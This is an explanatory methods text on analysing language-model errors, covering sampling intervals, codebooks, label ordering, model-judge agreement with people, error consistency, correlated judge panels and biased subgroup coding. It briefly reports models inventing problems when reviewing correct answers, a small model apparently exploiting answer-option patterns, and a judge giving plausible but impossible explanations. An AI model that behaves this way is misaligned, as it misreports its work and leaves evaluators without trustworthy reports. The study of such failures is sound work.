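Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of errors read, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

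A model may make a certain kind of error even if none appears in the sample. If 5% of all its errors were of that kind, a random sample of 60 errors would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). So when none of 60 sampled errors is of that kind, the true share may still be as high as about 5%.

| Errors read | 95% interval if a fifth are of one kind | Highest plausible share if none are |
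|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% to 33% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 15% to 26% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% | 0.7% |

Reading four times as many errors only halves the width of the confidence interval. A hundred errors are usually enough to learn which kinds are common, but they are a weak basis for comparing models. If over-readings make up 20 of 100 errors for one model and 30 of 100 for another, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten even if the true shares were equal.

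All these figures assume independent errors, so if a model answered several wordings of each item, the analyst should draw items at random and take one wrong answer from each.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

The sample should also include some correct answers. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, asked eight models to label internet memes and explain the labels. One meme shows water spilling away before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. All eight models correctly labelled the meme a metaphor, but their explanations left out the spilling and described the meme as a picture of how people absorb information.

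In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had people check models' reasoning on 80 items from eight social tests. Strong models noticed the relevant cues more than 80% of the time, but their success rate dropped by nearly 25 percentage points when they had to interpret them. One small model, trained only on whether its final answer was right, often did better on the final answer than on the reasoning before it. Wu and colleagues think it was picking up on patterns in the answer options.

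The problem is much more common in some tests than in others. In PsycheMME, it affected about half of the correct answers on when to speak. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which is not about social meaning, examines 237 reasoning traces and finds 24 with a correct answer and an error along the way. Most of those errors did no harm, because they were in side branches, the model repaired them, or they involved extra claims or small miscalculations that did not change the conclusion. Only 2 of the 237 traces lacked a valid argument for the correct answer. Reviewers should therefore record whether the answer depended on the mistake.

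Reviewing thirty correct answers is a reasonable start, though if all thirty have sound reasons, up to about 10% of the rest could still have bad ones. People should do this review themselves. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials, models tended to make up problems when they reviewed fully correct answers.

### From notes to a codebook

Once they have a sample, analysts can sort it as follows:

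1. Write a short note on each error before thinking about categories. The note should describe what the model missed or added and quote the words that show it.
2. Group the notes that describe the same mistake.
3. Write a definition for each group, with examples and a rule for doubtful cases. The resulting list of categories is the codebook.
4. Go back through the errors and give each one every label that applies. "None of these" and "unclear" should be among the choices.
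5. Have a second person label the same errors from the codebook alone, without seeing the first person's labels.
6. Discuss the disagreements and rewrite the definitions that caused them.
7. Relabel all the errors with the new codebook, then measure agreement on further errors that the two people have not discussed.

The notes need to be specific. Zhou and colleagues describe a meme in which a finger lifts a cat's nose so that its mouth opens. One model took the finger for a gesture telling the cat to be quiet. Half of the models failed to interpret another meme, which mocks people who will spend $1,000 on a phone but resent paying 99 cents for an app. "Misread the meme" would describe both errors, but only the second is about social meaning. It would be more useful to note that the first model got the picture wrong, while the others missed a familiar inconsistency in how people spend money.

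An entry in the codebook for over-readings might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Invented motive |
| Definition | The answer attributes a feeling or intention to someone, and nothing in the item supports it |
| Example | A guest says it's a bit warm, and the model answers that she resents her host |
| Near miss | She has just glanced at the closed window, and the model answers that she wants it open |
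| Doubtful cases | Do not use this label if the answer offers the motive only as one possibility among several |

Each error should be allowed more than one label because an answer can go wrong in several ways. In the haircut item, a model might answer that the colleague admires the woman's courage in facing cancer treatment. That answer takes "brave" literally and also invents an illness. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) instead instructs a model to create categories that don't overlap and to keep their number below a maximum. This produces a tidy chart, but someone then has to label the haircut answer as either a literal reading or an over-reading, which leaves one of the two errors unrecorded.

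The second person's disagreements often reveal a fault in the codebook. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compares a model's labels with those of human coders. In a Reddit dataset, the human coder had departed from the written definition in 66% of the cases where the model seemed to add a label wrongly and 74% of those where it seemed to miss one. Vague definitions also contributed to most of these apparent errors. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) recommends treating both human and model labels as open to revision.

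Step 7 uses fresh errors because two people who have just settled their differences will agree on the cases they discussed. Zhou and colleagues had two raters score the explanations for 90 randomly chosen memes. The raters compared notes after the first 15 and reached a kappa of 0.79 over all the items. A kappa for the last 75 alone would better test whether their shared understanding carried over to new cases.

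### A codebook for social misreadings

*PragReST*, the project that trained small models to compare what a speaker said with what they could have said, includes a codebook of error categories. GPT-4.1-mini read batches of wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, then proposed categories. The researchers merged near-duplicates and dropped categories that were too broad, too rare or unrelated to implied meaning. GPT-4.1-mini then assigned each error to every category that applied.

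| Category | What the model does | Errors before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intent | Fails to recover the speaker's goal, such as avoiding a topic or complaining politely | 40, then 22 |
| Literal bias | Relies on the literal wording when the context calls for another reading | 30, then 15 |
| Figurative or humour error | Fails to connect a metaphor or joke with its meaning | 8, then 4 |
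| Unsupported inference | Builds on weak cues, invents assumptions or rationalises a wrong answer | No decrease |
| Coherence error | Misjudges whether the text implies a link between two events | No decrease |

To check the labels, three people, two from the project and one outsider, independently coded 40 errors without knowing which model had made them. Their average kappa with one another was 0.63, and GPT-4.1-mini's average kappa with them was 0.61, so it applied the codebook about as consistently as they did.

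Those kappas are respectable, but they pool the decisions on all five categories. When the researchers averaged the kappas for the individual categories, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with people was 0.50, so agreement on at least one category was lower than the pooled figure. The forty errors also include only a few examples of the rarer kinds. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.5, did not help; its pooled kappa was 0.55.

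Some of the categories are loosely defined. A model that takes a hint literally has also missed the speaker's intent, so the first two categories will overlap. Since models usually give reasons for their wrong answers, "rationalises a wrong answer" could apply to almost any error.

The labelling method may also distort the comparison before and after training. The published accuracies imply that total errors fell by about a quarter, but errors labelled literal fell by half. Some of the extra fall may be real, but GPT-4.1-mini labelled each error partly by reading the model's reasoning, and the training taught models to write about the difference between literal and intended meanings. Such reasoning can make a wrong answer look less literal even if the model still chose the literal option. Having people label the answers without seeing the reasoning would show how large this effect is.

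### When the order of the labels decides the result

The most thorough test of this kind of sorting concerns mathematics, not social meaning. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure Compositional Collapse, a mistake in which a model identifies something it needs to solve a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved word problems in eleven languages and produced 2,316 usable answers, of which 1,546 were wrong. The problems were all versions of just eight, so they varied less than those numbers suggest.

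As judge, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for evidence of each kind of mistake separately. The main alternative to Collapse was Reasoning Drift, where the early steps are correct but a later one introduces an error that spreads. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and gave each wrong answer the first label that matched. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

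But half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. In round figures:

| Evidence found | Share of failures | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26% | Collapse | Collapse |
| Both | 50% | Collapse | Drift |
| Drift only | 15% | Drift | Drift |
| Neither | 9% | Other | Other |

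Collapse therefore accounts for 76% of failures in one order and 26% in the other, although the models' answers are the same. Putting Drift first made it the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Beesetty withdrew the original ranking and instead reports the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which does not depend on the order.

The weakest models had the most overlap, but even among the eight models that got at least 10% of the problems right, 39% of failures fitted several categories. Claude Sonnet 5, which was judging its own answers, was the only model whose leading category stayed the same after the change of order. Only 11% of its failures fitted several categories, compared with at least 30% for every other model. Its mistakes may have been easier to classify, or it may have judged its own work differently, and the study can't separate these explanations.

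Prejzner (2026) also sorted failures in order of priority when studying how compressed models use software tools in Polish. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* warns that the resulting labels are less definite than they appear.

### Agreement on the answer but not the category

Beesetty next asked native speakers of all eleven languages to judge 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93. On whether a wrong answer showed Collapse, kappa was 0.09. These are the 142 answers that the native speakers considered wrong:

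| | People: Collapse | People: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Claude: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 51%, when chance alone would have produced 46%.

Beesetty tested whether the category was too vague to use by having a different native speaker of each language judge the same 142 answers. On the 121 answers where the second group gave a definite verdict, the two groups of speakers agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while neither group's kappa with Claude reached 0.10. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently. The 0.66 may be slightly too high, because both groups had the same worked example and might have copied the same narrow reading from it. It also leaves out the 21 answers that the second group found unclear. Counting all of those as Collapse lowers kappa to 0.47, still far above the agreement with Claude.

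The instructions turned out to be most of the problem. Claude's differed from the people's in four ways:

- Its definition also covered details that the model had invented, while theirs covered only details that it had noticed.
- It had to look for every kind of mistake in every answer, while they answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had already judged wrong.
- It had no worked example.
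- It had to judge against the reference answer.

When Beesetty gave Claude the human instructions word for word, Claude's kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 answers that could be compared. Claude's new verdicts agreed with its earlier ones at only 0.20. Because the change removed all four differences at once, we don't know which mattered most.

A second model judge would not have exposed the problem. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the original instructions, its agreement on the category was 0.35 with Claude but no more than 0.09 with the people. Agreement between model judges is therefore poor evidence that a category is sound.

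An incomplete human sample could also have been misleading. When native speakers' labels had come back for only six of the languages, Claude and the native speakers found Collapse about equally often (62% and 59%), but those six happened to be the languages in which the models did best.

### Faulty translations that looked like model failures

In the full sample, Claude found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of people did. Beesetty looked for the items behind this gap and found that much of it came from one round with just two problems. Claude found Collapse 4.18 times as often as people in that round and 1.17 times as often outside it. The full-sample ratio is therefore weak evidence of a general bias in model judges.

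In the English version of these problems, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The reference answer of 89% counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted, but someone who reads only the Bengali should answer 11%, as the models did. All twelve models scored zero on this round in both languages. Of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample, Claude attributed 27 to Collapse, while the two groups of people attributed 4 and 8. One reviewer, without being asked about the translation, explained that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots.

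Beesetty had already run an automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation. It caught a Chinese problem in which eight vacant apartments per building had become all of them. It could not catch the missing spots because every number was still there, so someone had to read the problems to find errors of that kind.

Prejzner describes a similar fault. On some tasks the scorer failed any model that used a tool, but the prompt did not include this rule, so one model appeared to disobey instructions.

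Tests of social meaning are at least as vulnerable to translation errors. If a translation of the warm-room story left out the guest's glance at the closed window, a model that took her remark as small talk would seem to have read it too literally. Analysts would then count the translator's mistake as a weakness of the model in that language.

Beesetty tested one category on eight kinds of school mathematics problem, and treats the wider lesson as a hypothesis. The result from *PragReST* is consistent with that hypothesis. In that study, people and GPT-4.1-mini worked from the same definitions, and the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. So interpretive categories aren't necessarily unreliable, but nobody can assume that a model understands them as people do.

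### Letting a model write the report

Chirkova and colleagues use a model for the whole process. The model first describes the most important problem in each wrong answer. It then goes through the descriptions one at a time, assigning each to a type already on its list or adding a new type. This produces a list of named problems with a count for each.

The researchers compared this with their own analysis of 297 wrong answers from 12 datasets, which covered tasks such as translation and question answering but not social meaning. The strongest models described the same problem as the human annotator in about two thirds of cases (66% for GPT-4o).

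Two human annotators described the same problem in only 57% of 100 cases. Another model judged whether the descriptions matched, and it could be too strict. For example, it treated "the response is incomplete" and "generation was stopped too early" as different problems, although both describe an answer that hit its length limit. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models were better than people, but it does mean that two thirds is about as much agreement as anyone should expect from this method.

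The models were much worse at grouping the problems. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.14 against the human groups. It scored 0.73 on artificial data with clear-cut groups. For a task that involved rewriting offensive sentences politely, the human annotator counted 7 sentences that were still offensive and 6 refusals. GPT-4o used similar category names but counted 12 and 2. A developer could learn what goes wrong from either list, but would get a very different idea of how often each error happens.

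The annotators' counts can't be used to estimate how common each problem is, because the annotators skipped answers with several problems and kept at most eight examples of each problem per dataset. These rules made sense for building a varied collection.

Some of GPT-4o's explanations sounded plausible but could not be correct. In one case, the scorer searched for a name in Russian, but the model had written it in English. GPT-4o attributed the error to extra information in the answer, which can't cause a name to be missing. When the researchers let it list several problems, GPT-4o also tended to list three for every answer, so label counts from open-ended prompts may reflect this tendency more than the errors.

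The reports were useful for finding things to fix. On a task about dates, revisions based on two rounds of reports raised accuracy from 4% to 62%. The most common problem in the first report was that the scorer rejected correct answers because they included the date as well as the letter of the option.

There is some evidence that models can also propose good categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) uses 117 records of AI agents at work in which four software engineers had labelled the failures. Under the same labelling procedure, model-written categories matched the engineers' broad failure areas better (a score of 0.68) than a hand-written list of 20 categories did (0.52). A sensible approach is to let a model suggest categories and have people define and check them and read the examples behind any count that matters.

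### What to look for in a published taxonomy

A taxonomy that nobody has tested can still suggest what to look for, but readers shouldn't use its percentages to compare models. Before doing so, they should be able to find the following in the paper:

1. How the researchers chose the errors, how many they read and how many separate items these came from. A share based on 40 errors needs an interval.
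2. Whether someone removed faulty items and equally good readings first, and checked every language version against the original.
3. The full definitions and instructions, including any prompt. A category name alone isn't enough, since Claude applied one category in two quite different ways.
4. How many errors fit more than one category. If each error has only one label, the researchers should show what happens when they change the order of the categories. This takes one more pass over verdicts they already have.
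5. How many errors the coders found unclear or could not place, and whether the agreement figures leave them out.
6. Agreement between two people for each category, on errors that they did not use to write the definitions. High agreement on whether answers are correct is no substitute.
7. If a model did the labelling, its agreement with people for each category, across all the languages and kinds of item in the results. The people and the model should have had the same instructions.
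8. An explanation of any category that the model finds much more often than people do, from someone who has read the items where they differ.

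## Comparing the errors with those of people and other models

Sorting a model's errors doesn't show whether they are unique to that model. If people misread the same items, the items may be hard or faulty. If other models misread them, a second model is unlikely to catch the first one's mistakes.

Comparing how often people and models make each kind of error, as the PILAPS study did with literal readings, only partly answers this question, because two respondents can both make mostly literal errors without ever missing the same item.

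### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how far two respondents fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare people with vision models. It is kappa applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

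Observed agreement is the share of items that both respondents get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two unrelated respondents with the same accuracies would reach:

expected agreement = accuracy₁ × accuracy₂ + (1 − accuracy₁) × (1 − accuracy₂)

Suppose a person and a model each miss 10 of 100 items. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the result depends on how many misses they have in common:

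| Misses in common | Both right | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 87 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each respondent gave. If a guest hints that she wants the window open, and a person takes her remark as small talk while a model takes it as an insult, their error consistency rises because both are wrong. It therefore helps to also report how often two respondents gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, and more often if one option is especially tempting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this second measure to two large collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more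 often.

A gap in accuracy also limits how high error consistency can be. If a person misses 20 of 100 items and a model misses 5, error consistency can't exceed 0.35, even if the person missed all five items that the model missed. A low value for a very accurate model may only reflect that gap.

Small tests give uncertain estimates of error consistency. Two respondents who each miss 10 of 100 items independently will share at least three misses about 6% of the time, and three shared misses already give an error consistency of 0.22. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) added confidence intervals to a well-known ranking of vision models by their consistency with people. Every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours', so much of the ranking was unresolved. The broader finding that people resemble one another more than the models resemble people still held.

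That comparison between people is an essential baseline, because some items are hard for everyone. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 models name objects from their silhouettes and compared them with ten human observers. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. This was a vision task with 80 images, so it doesn't show how models misread remarks, but it does show that a model can be more accurate than people without finding the same things difficult.

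Individual items are more useful for error analysis than the overall score. Items that most people get right and the model gets wrong are the best place to look for misreadings peculiar to the model. Items that both people and the model get wrong, or that every model gets wrong, need to be checked for faults first.

### Predicting everyday norms

Models can also predict social norms more accurately than individual people while making the same mistakes as one another. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. In the United States, 555 people each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models predicted the average rating for every scenario, and the researchers averaged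 five predictions per scenario from each model.

They then calculated how far each model and each participant was from the human averages:

| Model | Average absolute error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, with whole-number predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

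GPT-4.5 came closer to the average judgement than any participant did. The result is nearly the same in the last column, which is a fairer comparison because participants could only give whole numbers.

The bigger problem is that the models predicted an average while people gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies may know that others disagree, but their rating of 8 still counts as an error of more than 3 points. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm rather than a personal preference. That is probably true of fighting in church, but less so of kissing at the movies.

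Beating every individual is also easier than it sounds, because individual opinions vary widely. The study's standard errors imply that a typical participant was about 1.6 points from the average. By a rough calculation not in the study, the average of six people's own ratings would have been about as accurate as GPT-4.5.

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) gave 320 people the same task as the models, which was to estimate the average ratings for the same 555 scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, partly because people tended to give extreme ratings even when estimating an average. The models' advantage is therefore real, at least for American norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which draws on ratings from 90 societies, gives a less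 favourable assessment of how well models know the differences between countries.

### The mistakes the models shared

Strimling and colleagues compared the models' mistakes using signed errors, calculated as the model's prediction minus the human average. A positive error means the model overestimated how accepting people were. The signed errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.29 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

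They looked more closely at the ten scenarios with GPT-4.5's largest errors. These are five of them:

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
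| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |

Three of the four models rated reading in church as much less acceptable than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured a congregation reading hymns or scripture, while the models treated it as private reading during the service. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely mention that it annoys people sitting nearby. All four also rated mumbling at the movies as less acceptable than people did. Mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk during a film, even though it usually sounds like a fault.

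These explanations are conjecture, as Strimling and colleagues say. Nobody asked the participants what they had pictured. Mumbling could also have averaged 4 because some people imagined a whisper to a friend and others imagined a stranger muttering behind them.

Across all ten scenarios, the three later models erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 30 cases. Among the clear exceptions, GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction on reading in church, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on writing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 made its worst error on waving to a friend, where the other three came within about a point of the human average.

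Strimling and colleagues suggest that the shared errors may reflect a limit on what models can learn from text alone. But three models trained mostly on text judged the waving scenario well, so at least the other models' error on it wasn't due to such a limit.

### How much of the overlap comes from the human average

The study compared every model with the same human averages, which are imperfect. If the 40 or so people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, all four models will appear too lenient. Their errors will then be correlated even if the models have nothing in common.

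The study doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The median standard error of the human averages is 0.32, and the models' average errors suggest that their signed errors have a standard deviation of about 1. The correlation from the shared noise is then

noise variance / (standard deviation₁ × standard deviation₂) ≈ 0.32² / (1 × 1) ≈ 0.1

Allowing for this noise would leave correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.55, so most of the overlap needs another explanation. The human data could still explain part of it. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and all of the models would seem to err together wherever Prolific users differ from other Americans. The standard error does not account for such differences.

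*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) demonstrates the same effect by changing only the number of people whose answers form the reference. The study had 100 human answers for each item and measured how varied the errors of 32 models were. On one dataset, the models' errors were as varied as those of 4.2 randomly chosen people. When the reference used only five of the 100 human answers, the figure fell to 3.4, although the models' answers were the same. A study with few annotators per item will therefore make models' errors look more alike than they are.

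### Right direction, wrong size

The norms study could detect shared errors because it measured how far each prediction was from the human average and in which direction. Many tests only check whether a model gets the direction of a social inference right. All three models would get full marks on such a test in the experiment by Mühlenbernd, where a speaker who said a bicycle cost "$500" seemed more competent than one who said "about $500".

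Mühlenbernd introduced two measures to test whether the models' inferences were also the right size. The Effect Size Ratio is the size of the model's effect divided by the size of the human effect. The Calibration Deviation Score is the average distance of these ratios from 1, so 0 is a perfect match. Suppose people rate the precise speaker 1 point more competent and 0.5 points more helpful, while a model's ratings differ by 2 points and 0.25 points. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which are 1 and 0.5 away from 1, so the score is 0.75.

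The human data came from 371 people, who rated speakers in six short dialogues for qualities such as competence, helpfulness and pedantry. These are the models' Calibration Deviation Scores over ten effects, with four prompts:

| Model | Same instructions as people | Consider other wordings | Consider knowledge and motives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
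| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

When given the same instructions as people, Gemini exaggerated most of the effects. A model that ignored the wording and rated every speaker identically would have a ratio of 0 for every effect and a score of 1, which is better than Gemini's score. This is partly because the measure limits the penalty for an effect that is too small to 1 but sets no limit on the penalty for exaggeration. The score should therefore be reported alongside the results for direction, since Gemini got the direction of every effect right and a model that ignored the wording would fail on direction.

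Claude Sonnet 4 exaggerated the overall difference between precise and approximate speakers, with a score of 0.85 on those five effects. But it judged the influence of the situation quite well, with a score of 0.23 on the five effects that measured how much more precision mattered in some situations than in others. A single average would hide this second result.

Asking the models to consider other things the speaker could have said increased the exaggeration in Claude and Gemini, while asking them to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced it. But the second prompt also warned against assuming a single motive and requested a "balanced social evaluation", which may simply have pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale. That would help a model that exaggerates and do little for one that doesn't, which is the pattern in the table.

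Nguyen and Rosseel found a similar gap between direction and size in their study of spelling. GPT-5's average ratings of individual tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with people's. A high correlation is easy to achieve on this task, because nearly everyone considers "c u tonite" less formal than "see you tonight". Their simple program, which rated every conventional tweet 99 or 100 and every unconventional one 0 or 1, reached a correlation of 0.72.

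A harder test is whether the model's ratings fall by the right amount when the spelling changes. On these differences, GPT-5's correlation with people dropped to 0.52 and the simple program's to about zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 12 models, with 0.58. People also agree less with each other about the differences. An individual's correlation with the average of the others ranged from 0.25 for age to 0.42 for carefulness, so 0.52 is a reasonable result, although GPT-5 had the advantage of having its ratings averaged over many runs.

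The average changes show where GPT-5 went wrong. Carefulness is on a scale from 0 to 100, and age is in years:

| Spelling change | Carefulness, people | Carefulness, GPT-5 | Age, people | Age, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "late" to "l8" | −34 | −62 | −12 | −13 |
| "working" to "workin" | −41 | −53 | −12 | −10 |
| "certainly" to "certianly" | −50 | −72 | −8 | −11 |
| "should" to "shpuld" | −57 | −73 | −8 | −10 |

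GPT-5 rated writers as more careless than people did for all seven types of spelling in the study, by 12 to 27 points. The largest gap was for numbers in place of letters, which people may see as a deliberate style. GPT-5 also lowered its age estimates about as much for typos as for deliberate spellings, whereas people treated typos as a weaker sign of youth. A writing assistant with these tendencies would overestimate how careless casual writers seem to their readers, even though it ranks the tweets well.

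### What shared errors mean for panels of judges

Researchers often have several models judge the same answers and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the judges make different mistakes, and in SycoEval-EM two of the three judges made the same one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli recorded whether each model was right or wrong on each item and calculated the correlation between every pair of models. For two equally accurate models, this correlation is the same as error consistency. The average, 0.391, goes into a formula from survey statistics:

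effective votes = judges / [1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation]

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, so the panel is roughly equivalent to two judges whose errors are unrelated. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 such judges.

The panel of judges was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel, once by 6.5 percentage points. Identifying the best member requires human answers for comparison.

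All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been unrelated. Disagreement still helped identify errors, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the disputed items. People who reviewed only those items would find about nine tenths of the panel's errors, but they would have to check two thirds of all items and would miss the errors in the unanimous verdicts, which seemed the most certain. A review should therefore also include a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

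Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets, but simulated these people by drawing answers at random from the pool for each item. Real people have habits that carry over from one item to the next, so ten of them might be worth less. People also disagreed about many of the items, and on those a "wrong" judge may only have sided with a large minority. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 votes, which is better but still far from nine.

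Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer models and a much larger panel of 32 judges from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By the same formula, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the three datasets.

A vote count compares the judges with a single right answer, which works poorly for ambiguous remarks. Li and colleagues therefore also tested how well the panel reproduced the full spread of human answers. If 60% of people choose one reading and 40% another, about 19 of the 32 judges should choose the first. The panel's answers matched the human spread about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would. The researchers project that doubling the panel to 64 judges would improve the match by the equivalent of at most about a tenth of a person.

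Most of this evidence is about logical relations between sentences, so the exact figures may not apply to hints or irony. In the test closest to social meaning, a different panel of 32 models classified 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. That panel was equivalent to 1.7 independent votes and matched the spread of human judgements about as well as 1.5 people, so there is little reason to expect panels to do better on social judgements.

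Choosing the judges carefully helps more than adding judges. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven judges. Starting with a panel of the most accurate judges, they could always raise both its accuracy and the variety of its errors by replacing one or two members. The replacements were less accurate, ranking 15th or lower, but made different mistakes. Choosing replacements for variety raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain could be smaller on new items, because they chose and tested the new panels on the same items.

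People make different mistakes from models. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports that averaging several models' estimates improved them very little, because the models made similar errors. Combining the models' estimates with people's worked better, although the people were much less accurate on their own.

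## Checking whose words are misread

Suppose researchers want to know what share of people express loneliness in interviews in each of two groups of 500. The true rate is 40% in both groups, or 200 people in each. A model labels the interviews with 90% accuracy in both groups, but all 50 errors in the first group are missed cases, while all 50 in the second are false positives.

| Group | Truly lonely | Missed | Invented | Measured rate | Accuracy | Kappa |
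|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 50 | 0 | 30% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Second | 200 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |

The researchers would report a gap of 20 percentage points that does not exist. The gap would pass a significance test, because chance would produce one this large less than once in a million times, and interviewing more people would only make the false result look more certain. Accuracy and kappa would not reveal the error, because they are nearly the same for both groups, and neither would the overall rate, because the model labels the correct number of people as lonely, 400 of the 1,000.

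The measured rate in any group depends on two kinds of error:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The miss rate is the share of real cases that the model misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. If both rates are the same in every group, the errors can shrink a real gap but can't create one. If both rates are 10%, for example, two groups with true rates of 60% and 20% will have measured rates of 58% and 26%.

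*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a comparison in a standard regression is unbiased when the errors average zero for every combination of the characteristics in the analysis. A model whose errors cancel out for women as a whole and for refugees as a whole may still misread refugee women.

### Refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found errors of this kind in real interviews. In 2,407 transcripts, Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the transcripts, marking whether each answer expressed, for example, a religious aspiration or a low educational ambition. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two Llama 2 models coded answers for 19 such themes, using a definition and four worked examples for each.

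The researchers used an F-test to check whether a speaker's characteristics, taken together, predicted a model's errors better than chance would. The characteristics included refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. They predicted the errors of all three language models on many themes.

ChatGPT was 90.9% accurate, about the same as the model in the calculation above, but its errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did, and the child's sex made no clear difference. When ChatGPT did the coding, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents seemed to have low ambitions more often for sons than for daughters. A charity that used ChatGPT's codes to plan its school programmes would have focused on parents of sons instead of refugees.

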